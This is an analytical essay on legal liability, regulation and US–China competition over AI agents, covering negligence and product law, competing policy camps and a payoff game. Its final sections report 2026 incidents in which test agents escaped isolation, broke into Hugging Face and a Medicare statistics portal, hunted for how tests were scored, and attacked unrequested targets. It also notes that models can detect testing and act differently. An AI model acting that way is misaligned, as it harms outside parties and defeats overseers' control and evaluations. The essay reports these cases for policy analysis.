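The 2% is the weak point in the warehouse calculation. Insurers have records of how often ordinary fans fail, but nobody has them for a new agent in a job that no agent has done before. With a $200,000 cut-off and a $20 million loss, the company is negligent only if the yearly chance of a fire is above 1%. The neighbour's expert might put that chance at 5%, for an expected loss of $1 million, while the company's expert might put it at 0.1%, for an expected loss of $20,000. Both could be honest, and if the court can't choose between them, the neighbour loses, because the person who sues has to prove the case.

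Judges and juries seldom do the arithmetic. They look at what other careful companies do, or at what a trade body recommends, but a new technology has few customs to compare with. Tests can narrow the range, because engineers can put an agent through the same simulated job hundreds of times, which they could never do with a human caretaker. If each run stood for a year of work, 300 independent runs without a fire would give about 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one was below 1%. The result would only be as reliable as the simulation, and the worst fires may start in conditions nobody thought to simulate.

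Strict liability can also shift the burden of uncertainty to the company, because the neighbour would not have to prove how likely the fire was. The company would still have to estimate that likelihood when deciding whether to buy the cut-off, but it can test the system and would have to pay for the damage if it guessed wrong. That incentive is limited by what the company is worth. A firm with $5 million in assets and no insurance has little more reason to prevent a $20 million fire than a $5 million one.

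### The developer, the employer and the principal

The neighbour could also sue the developer under product liability. American courts have sometimes classed software as a service, which product liability does not cover, but Herbosch expects them to accept AI agents as products. The neighbour would then have to show a defect. If the product departed from the developer's own design, for example because of a faulty temperature sensor, it has a manufacturing defect, and the developer is liable however careful it was. If the design itself is the problem, the neighbour generally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. This involves the same cost-benefit reasoning as negligence, with the same unknown numbers. A developer may also be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable risk.

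Most errors by AI agents come from the way developers train them, so courts would probably treat these errors as design defects. Herbosch would reclassify some of them as manufacturing defects, which carry strict liability. If "the product" means only the finished model's numerical parameters, training data resembles a component, like the steel in a car, and bad data resembles a manufacturing flaw. If the product includes the training process, the data is part of the design. No settled case law treats data as a component, and the idea is somewhat forced, because a developer that trains a model on a large part of the internet, exactly as planned, has not departed from its design. The theory also would not cover errors that don't come from bad data, and an agent trained on excellent data may still make mistakes such as switching off the wrong fan.

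Product liability has a bigger gap for office agents, because it doesn't cover purely economic loss, and negligence law sometimes doesn't either. The burnt building is covered because it is property damage. But an office agent mostly handles money, contracts and records, so its typical victim may have lost a great deal without any injury or property damage. That person would have to rely on a contract or on a special duty, such as the duty not to mislead customers.

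If a careless human caretaker had switched off the fan, the neighbour would have an easier case. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised them well. Some scholars, including Anat Lior, would apply this rule to AI agents by analogy. Herbosch thinks the analogy is misplaced because current law treats AI systems as tools. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and software has no legal duty to breach.

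A company that employs a caretaker can be liable for harm the caretaker causes even if the company itself was not at fault. If it replaces the caretaker with an agent, it is liable only if somebody can prove it was careless. Its neighbours are then worse protected, even if the warehouse is no safer than before. Ayres and Balkin's approach suggests holding the company to the standard it would have faced if a person had done the job. A legislature could enact this in a few lines, and it may be the most useful single change available under existing principles.

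Agency law, which Kolt uses to analyse AI agents, matters mainly when an agent deals with outsiders in a company's name. A human agent's promise binds the principal if the agent had the authority to make it, or seemed to the outsider to have it. A court that treats the software as a tool reaches a similar result more directly, because whatever the tool sends is the company's own message. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a long-established claim. Treating the agent as a tool also answers Chesterman's worry that a user could disown an agent that exceeded its authority, because a tool has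 no authority to exceed.

### How much would have to change

Whichever claim the neighbour brings, she must still show what caused the fire. Well-made agents sometimes err too, so the developer can say that better training would not have prevented this error. Herbosch borrows an answer from medical malpractice. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, some courts award damages for the lost chance of recovery. Suppose better training would have prevented 30% of such fires, and the neighbour lost $20 million. She would receive $6 million under this approach, but nothing under the ordinary rule, which asks whether better training would more likely than not have prevented the fire. American courts mostly confine the lost-chance doctrine to medicine. The European Union considered a presumption that a proven fault had caused the harm, but did not adopt one.

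Herbosch therefore wants more change than the phrase "existing law" suggests. His economic analysis favours strict liability for developers, because they can usually reduce the risk most cheaply. He makes an exception where a well-informed user chose to take the risk, so a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate should answer for the result. He makes another exception where much of the benefit goes to the public. An early crash of a self-driving car may help the developer make later cars safer, but the victim gets nothing from that improvement and the developer can't charge for all of its value. He would spread such losses through compulsory insurance or public subsidies. He acknowledges that American law does little of this today, but everything he proposes already exists somewhere in the law, and none of it requires a new kind of legal person.

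His confidence rests on a description of AI that is becoming dated. He limits the article to "weak" AI, which performs specific tasks, and argues that its harms fall into categories anyone can identify, such as wrong diagnoses and car crashes. The harms of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million are much harder to categorise. He accepts that the boundary of weak AI will blur as agents take on more kinds of task. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, a shorter article for Lawfare, Herbosch (2025) accepts that further progress may require more fundamental reform, with more attention to the agent's own behaviour.

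### AI as a normal technology

Courts mostly act after the damage is done, so the case for adapting existing law also needs an account of what governments should do beforehand. Its supporters can point to American regulators, who spent years before ChatGPT applying their existing rules on jobs, credit, housing and public benefits to predictive software, as *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recounts. The best-known argument for building on such work comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and that it will take decades to transform the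 economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly because it takes time to put a new method to use. Companies first have to build products, and then their customers have to reorganise their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even longer delays where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

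Hospitals have good reason for such caution. A sepsis detection tool sold by the software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the test data but was no help with a new patient. Ordinary office use of AI was also limited. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption stays this slow, legislatures and courts will have time to adjust the rules as problems appear.

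Narayanan and Kapoor argue that engineers have many ways to control an AI system between trusting its training and having a person approve every action. A person who has to approve everything tends to approve without checking. Engineers can instead give a program only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, alert a person when something looks wrong, or add a circuit breaker like the one on the warehouse fan. The two expect the market to encourage much of this, because a business has little use for an agent that keeps making mistakes, and they want regulation to fill the gaps.

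Those who favour adapting existing law would also place most defences against criminals outside the model. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender plans to advertise shoes or steal passwords. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest customers, but a mail filter can check incoming messages for signs of fraud.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but thought that the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. They call a measure extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies for what their customers might do, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency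 order. In their view, the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They don't reject every such measure, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest step on which reasonable people can disagree.

They mainly oppose attempts to keep capable models out of most people's hands. They argue that AI has no ingredient as scarce as the enriched uranium in a bomb, and that openly published models trail the best private ones by only a few months. To make the restriction last, a government would have to control what companies and researchers could publish. The United States tried something similar with encryption, limiting exports and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his software. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

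They would spend the effort on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means AI-assisted security tests for hospitals, schools and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. For biological weapons, it means better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

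Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the federal government has so far done little of what they recommend. The president can restrict a handful of companies much more easily, though that doesn't show restriction would work. The adaptation view still relies on abilities that its own advocates say the American government lacks.

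### The reply from AI Futures

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, answered the 2025 essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that comparisons with electricity would stop being useful. Much of their disagreement with the essay follows from that forecast, but some of their objections hold without it.

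One objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis detector, while its doctors can start typing their cases into ChatGPT right away. AI Futures cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to count hours of use, because surveys like these count occasional users as well as heavy ones. AI Futures replies that hours can mislead too, because an official could base a major policy on a single chatbot conversation. AI Futures is most concerned about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis.

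AI Futures accepts that monitoring and access limits work as controls while AI systems are about as capable as people. For more capable systems, it compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence service needs good computer security, but it also has to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. Similarly, access limits may not hold a very capable agent for long, so the goals its training has given it also matter.

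The two groups also disagree about how to act when the odds are unknown, much like the warehouse experts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as in poker. They would not base restrictions on estimates of an AI catastrophe, because those estimates have neither. AI Futures answers that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain it was safe. It cites early March 2020, when some commentators declined to plan for a pandemic because the worst forecasts still rested on unproven assumptions. AI Futures has the stronger argument when precautions impose little burden. Its argument is less persuasive for heavy restrictions, since anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to justify almost any burden.

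Despite their disagreements, both groups support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and AI Futures describes its opponents as about 75% allies.

### The 2025 predictions a year later

The economic prediction has held up so far. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson found in 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But one year is a weak test of a claim about decades, and a forecast of self-improving AI within two to ten years is also consistent with an ordinary first year.

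Military adoption moved faster than either group's general outlook suggests. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than AI Futures' scenario had placed such deals. The contracts show that a large and cautious institution can commit quickly, although they don't amount to widespread use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already discounted an experiment in which a model talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give willingly. A system that won debates or raised more money than a human fundraiser would therefore not prove them wrong. They also left open how much allowance to make for human limits such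 as impatience, which could decide the result of a long argument with a machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more guarded about cyber-security. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. By May 2026 they still thought defenders could keep up, but warned that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that poorly defended hospitals, schools and power grids were at real risk.

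Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment rather than development has held up worst. The agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 did so while their developers were testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were not catastrophes, and that developers find and fix such faults through testing. But they had relied on testing to catch dangerous behaviour before it could hurt anyone, and in these cases the agents harmed outsiders during the tests. Slow adoption gives lawmakers no extra time to deal with harm that occurs before a product goes on sale.

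## The case that competition between states limits what rules are possible

The new-concepts view and the adaptation view both rest on the assumption that a government is willing to restrict its own developers. The competition-first view concerns what happens once it does. An American law applies to American companies and to foreign firms that sell in the United States, but not to a Chinese laboratory that sells only in China. If the law makes American developers test each new model for six months before release, their Chinese competitors gain six months. Developers in another country may then release the same dangerous systems slightly later.

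Companies already think about one another in this way. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate and often conflicting views of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outperform people at most valuable tasks. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each let the company relax its safeguards if others do. He adds that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He blames competition for part of the change, though he concedes that practice has made some testing faster.

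Governments and developers have proposed three ways to deal with rivalry between states: keep the lead and avoid binding rules, slow down together, or compete in some areas while cooperating in others.

### Keep the lead

In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). On this view, the worst outcome is for a hostile government to have the most capable systems, and any rule that slows American developers makes that more likely. Supporters could add that a government can tighten a lax rule after an accident but may never regain a lost lead.

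The administration's domestic plans fit this position. A policy framework that the White House proposed in 2026 would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to the summary in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. The summary was written by a machine and has not yet been checked.

In place of binding rules, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the four layers of control they accepted. Each company should monitor what its models can do, including in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical threats, and make sure that those models don't unintentionally break into other systems. An internal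 team and an independent outsider should each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee should receive both sets of findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which may later become law.

No court can enforce any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, asked why the rules weren't tougher, said the executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An outside auditor could well catch a badly isolated test before an agent escapes from it. But nothing in the four layers requires a company to slow down, and a company under pressure from a competitor could drop its commitments without breaking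 the law.

The administration has been less hands-off in practice. In June 2026, government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). So the US government will restrict its own developers when it is worried enough. As Rasser's title suggests, a government without standing rules may have few choices between ignoring a problem and switching a product off.

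The competition-first argument applies only to rules that would slow the development of the most capable models, which is a narrower set than its supporters sometimes imply. A law that makes a warehouse company pay for a fire caused by the AI agent running its ventilation, or that holds a bank's agent to lending law, would barely affect the race with China. The argument may apply to strict liability for developers, since that could make them delay a release.

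### Slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They agree with much of the argument that competition limits what rules are possible. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). But they drew a different conclusion, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown before one is needed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask anyone to stop or pause.

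The timing helped, because OpenAI had revealed that month that its agents had escaped a test and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to pace progress to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI went further, writing in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

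Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, makes the fullest version of the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in the July break-ins a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation to support this.

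Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that matter now. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show those faults, so he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
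2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei says that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Amodei's conditions for the third step are close to the administration's position. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and do more to stop the theft of models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states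 must not build powerful AI first. He and Trump both want to keep the lead, but Amodei would give up some of it for safety.

Amodei's position in the industry makes some people distrust the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would benefit the leading company. This is a good reason to have a government set the pace instead of the companies, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

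### Compete in some areas, cooperate in others

The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) held a 2024 seminar with people from AI companies, governments and universities on both sides of the Pacific, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The convenors' report recommends "co-opetition", in which countries keep competing for business but cooperate where all of them gain. PECC calls racing for hegemony "a risky zero-sum tactic" and puts the possible economic gain from AI at $4.4 trillion a year. Where countries can't collaborate, the convenors would settle for open dialogue and peaceful co-existence.

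They also suggest that rivals who disagree about how dangerous AI is could agree on a test and on what each will do if a model reaches a certain score. They would not first have to agree on how likely that is. A government that thinks the danger is remote loses little by signing, because it expects never to have to act. The scheme depends on a reliable test, though, and speakers at the seminar warned that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

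*Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, proposes starting cooperation in particular fields. They analysed 714 documents from the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and chose agriculture, education, health, environmental monitoring and cyber-security. Their evidence shows that these organisations describe AI in compatible ways, but not that the United States and China would cooperate. China belongs to neither NATO nor the OECD. Cyber-security is also an odd choice for a list meant to minimise security concerns, because a country that reveals a weakness in its power grid shows a possible attacker where to strike.

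Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, takes a similar middle position on national security grounds. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, he proposes blocking Chinese access to technology that threatens American security and keeping most other trade. He argues that a complete break would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade and leave China with less to lose from invading Taiwan.

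Joint work on crop diseases or hospital software is worthwhile, but it doesn't change the race for the most capable models. It is also hard to separate from that race. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI often rely on the same system, so an inspector checking one use would also see secrets about the other. They suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel, which would require military systems to carry visible marks or run on separate hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government customers and rich markets. Distinguishing military systems in this way would make it easier to tell what countries were cooperating on, but the member companies would also decide who else could compete.

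### A game with invented numbers

A simple game shows why reasonable people can reach different answers. Suppose two powers each decide whether to restrain their developers or race. If both restrain them, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, they spend more and neither gets ahead, so each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

With these payoffs, each power does better by racing, whether the other races (1 instead of 0) or holds back (4 instead of 3). So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses the term to describe the AI companies' position.

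Now suppose racing can cause an accident in which each power loses 15. The chance of an accident is 0.10 if one power races and 0.15 if both do. Each power's expected loss is 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 in the first case and 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 in the second.

| Choices | Payoffs before accidents | Payoffs after expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for its rival | 2.5 for the racer, -1.5 for its rival |
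| Both race | 1 each | -1.25 each |

If the rival shows restraint, a power now gets 3 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. If the rival races, it gets -1.5 from restraint and -1.25 from racing. Each power does best by matching the other, so the game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and mutual restraint is much better. Neither power wants to cheat on a deal that it expects the other to keep. But a power that expects the other to race will race too, even if it knows that the result may be very bad.

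The decision then depends on p, the probability each power assigns to the other complying. The expected value of restraint is 3p - 1.5(1 - p), and that of racing is 2.5p - 1.25(1 - p). Restraint has the higher expected value when p is above one third, so if each power puts p at 0.7, both should restrain.

More powers make this harder. If one defector does as much damage as several, the case for restraint depends on the chance that all the others comply. This assumption is close to the PECC report's warning that even one defecting state or company hurts everyone. If each of the others has a 0.7 chance of complying, the chance that they all do is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with three powers and 0.34 with four, which is only just enough. With five it falls to 0.24 and restraint is no longer worthwhile, even though each power is as likely to comply as before.

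These numbers are illustrative, but they show how even a small change in one of them can change what a power should do. The three camps disagree mainly about how large the shared loss would be, how much a lead is worth, and whether other powers would keep a deal.

### How large the shared loss would be

Let L be the loss from an accident. If L is below 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again and racing is always the better choice. If L is above 20, restraint is better whatever the rival does. If L is between 10 and 20, restraint is better only when the chance that the rival complies is above 20/L - 1, which is two thirds when L is 12 and one ninth when L is 18.

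The AI Futures Project puts the possible loss much higher than the administration does, because it fears people will permanently lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Its member Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recommends pausing AI research at once and trying very hard for a deal. Yet if China seems determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they can without losing. The game can explain this. If the accident chance with one racer is 0.14 instead of 0.10, it is nearly as high as with two, so restraining alone removes hardly any risk. L would then have to be above 100 before restraint was the better choice against a rival that raced.

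The White House Accord targets the other part of the calculation, the chance of an accident. Suppose its controls halved both probabilities. A lone racer would then get 4 - 0.75 = 3.25, which is more than the 3 it gets from restraint, and the powers would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would race and get about -0.1 each. That is a large improvement on -1.25 if they were going to race anyway, but it leaves each of them about 3 worse off if they could have reached a deal.

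Writers disagree about whether racing makes accidents more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got and so assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Fast progress that everyone could observe might therefore be safer than slow progress in secret. Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it leads developers to cut corners with systems they don't yet know how to control. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

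Kreps's argument depends on rivals being able to see one another's progress. She admits that this is a prisoner's dilemma of its own, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. A close race gives states more reason to hide their progress, so the speed she favours could destroy the openness needed to make that speed safe.

The game also assumes that the racing powers bear the losses from an accident. In July 2026 the immediate victims were outside companies. If most of the loss falls on others, a developer that considers only its own losses will behave as if L were small. This is a reason to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which a country can start doing on its own.

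### Whether a lead would be decisive

Small changes in the value of a lead can determine which choice is better, regardless of trust. If racing alone were worth 5 before accidents instead of 4, the racer would get 3.5, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. If falling behind were worth 0.5 before accidents instead of 0, a power that restrained alone would get -1, compared with -1.25 from joining the race. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

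Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, illustrate the case for a decisive lead by imagining one country with the equivalent of tens of millions of leading scientists in every data centre, all working on missiles, drones and cyberattacks. That country could probably win any conventional war, and it might attack before its rivals caught up.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the United States and Russia, at least, could still destroy an attacker with nuclear weapons. Either AGI leaves this deterrent intact and the winner of the race does not rule the world, or AGI breaks it and everybody is in danger, including the winner. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the few commentators to address this, who expects superintelligent systems to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

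They are unsure about this for several reasons. The American arsenal is divided among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, and the weapons aren't connected to a network that an attacker could enter. Submarines hide in deep water, and no amount of intelligence changes how poorly seawater carries engine noise. But the systems that transmit launch orders may be easier to attack.

A threatened country would also respond. It could let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless somebody keeps cancelling it. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and ruin the climate for everyone. Each of these measures would help preserve deterrence but make accidental nuclear war more likely. A country close to a decisive lead could therefore be in more danger than before.

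The political scientist James Fearon is more confident that deterrence would survive. A first strike has to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more about AI helping individuals and small groups to make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that a lead over China does little to reduce.

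Deterrence protects only what a country would risk nuclear war to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that they would stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. They expect that if the United States lost the race, it could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. That is a much smaller loss for Americans than Trump's slogan implies, but it would matter far more to Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and depends on American support.

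Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller points out that a government might attack a rival's AI facilities because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. He says a state could discourage an attack by making its facilities hard to destroy, threatening retaliation, or offering the potential attacker something that makes waiting more attractive, such as information or shared technology. Threatening retaliation works poorly against sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. A president who says publicly that the winner of the AI race takes everything also gives the losing side a reason to act before the race ends.

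Others question what "lead" means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. Wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies, and he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Theft may also shrink a lead. Brundage thinks that the leading companies are far from ready to stop a determined state from stealing their models. After such a theft, other countries would be close behind, limited mainly by their computing power.

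In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) likens AGI to the internet and radio more than to the atom bomb. She sees it as an information technology that would have military effects only once somebody had connected it to aircraft, pipelines or other equipment. This suggests that a lead in AGI would bring an advantage more slowly than the race rhetoric implies. But the comparison also suggests that a treaty would be hard to reach. States have made binding agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but they have produced only expert reports and voluntary measures on cyberattacks, and nothing on automation. Leaders face less pressure to give up an advantage when nobody can see or count the harms.

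### Whether the others would keep a deal

With five powers, restraint becomes worthwhile again if each trusts every other at 0.76 instead of 0.7. Public statements in the autumn of 2026 did not help build that trust. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei's own language had made this charge easier to make. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, Falcucci notes that Amodei calls China's government authoritarian and a Chinese lead a grave danger, yet hopes it will negotiate. Falcucci would begin instead with what both countries stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed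 to limit nuclear missiles.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far the United States can get without a deal. Amodei's extra year or two might fit within the American lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years longer than the lead allows, so the plan has to include China from early on. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to signal that it is serious. In the game, the pause is meant to convince China that the chance of American compliance is above one third. Pausing would use up some of the lead, and the United States couldn't recover that time if China ignored the signal.

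How many powers the deal would need is also unclear. If only American and Chinese developers can build the most dangerous systems, the two-power game applies and 0.7 is more than enough. If openly published models are as close behind as Kapoor and Narayanan think, the deal would need more powers. However, a small country with few chips probably can't do as much damage by defecting as the United States could. The powers would also influence one another's decisions, whereas the figure of 0.24 is calculated as if they decided independently. If Washington and Beijing both kept a deal, most others would find it easier to join and riskier to stay out, because the two could withhold chips and market access.

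Both governments would still want proof of compliance. Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply some of it for American companies, but Beijing has little reason to believe evaluators that an American company invited in, and Anthropic can't send any to companies in Hangzhou.

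## Who answers when a system goes beyond its instructions

If the new-concepts view is right, AI agents will do harm that no person chose, and courts will struggle to find anyone to hold responsible. On the adaptation view, a court that looks will find a company that could have prevented the harm. Both expectations can be checked against several incidents in 2026 in which agents broke into other people's computers.

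### Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The models got out of the test and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network, and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

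OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated joined the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test in Hugging Face's data, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, which nobody had asked them to do either.

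The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private test material into a public dataset, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said customer data and the service were unaffected.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before July. OpenAI concedes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Hugging Face also had security weaknesses, and a court might reduce its compensation because of them.

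Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its side three days later and linked it to the intrusion. The company acknowledged its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### The Medicare portal

The other well-documented case began a month earlier and became public two months later. As part of an internal test of an agent's abilities, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent copied unpublished statistics and parts of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

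The Medicare case is better evidence than the attack on Hugging Face for the view that new concepts are needed, even though it did less damage. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was in a hacking test, so it had at least been told to hack something. The Medicare agent was given an ordinary research task, and it broke in after a refusal that would have stopped most people.

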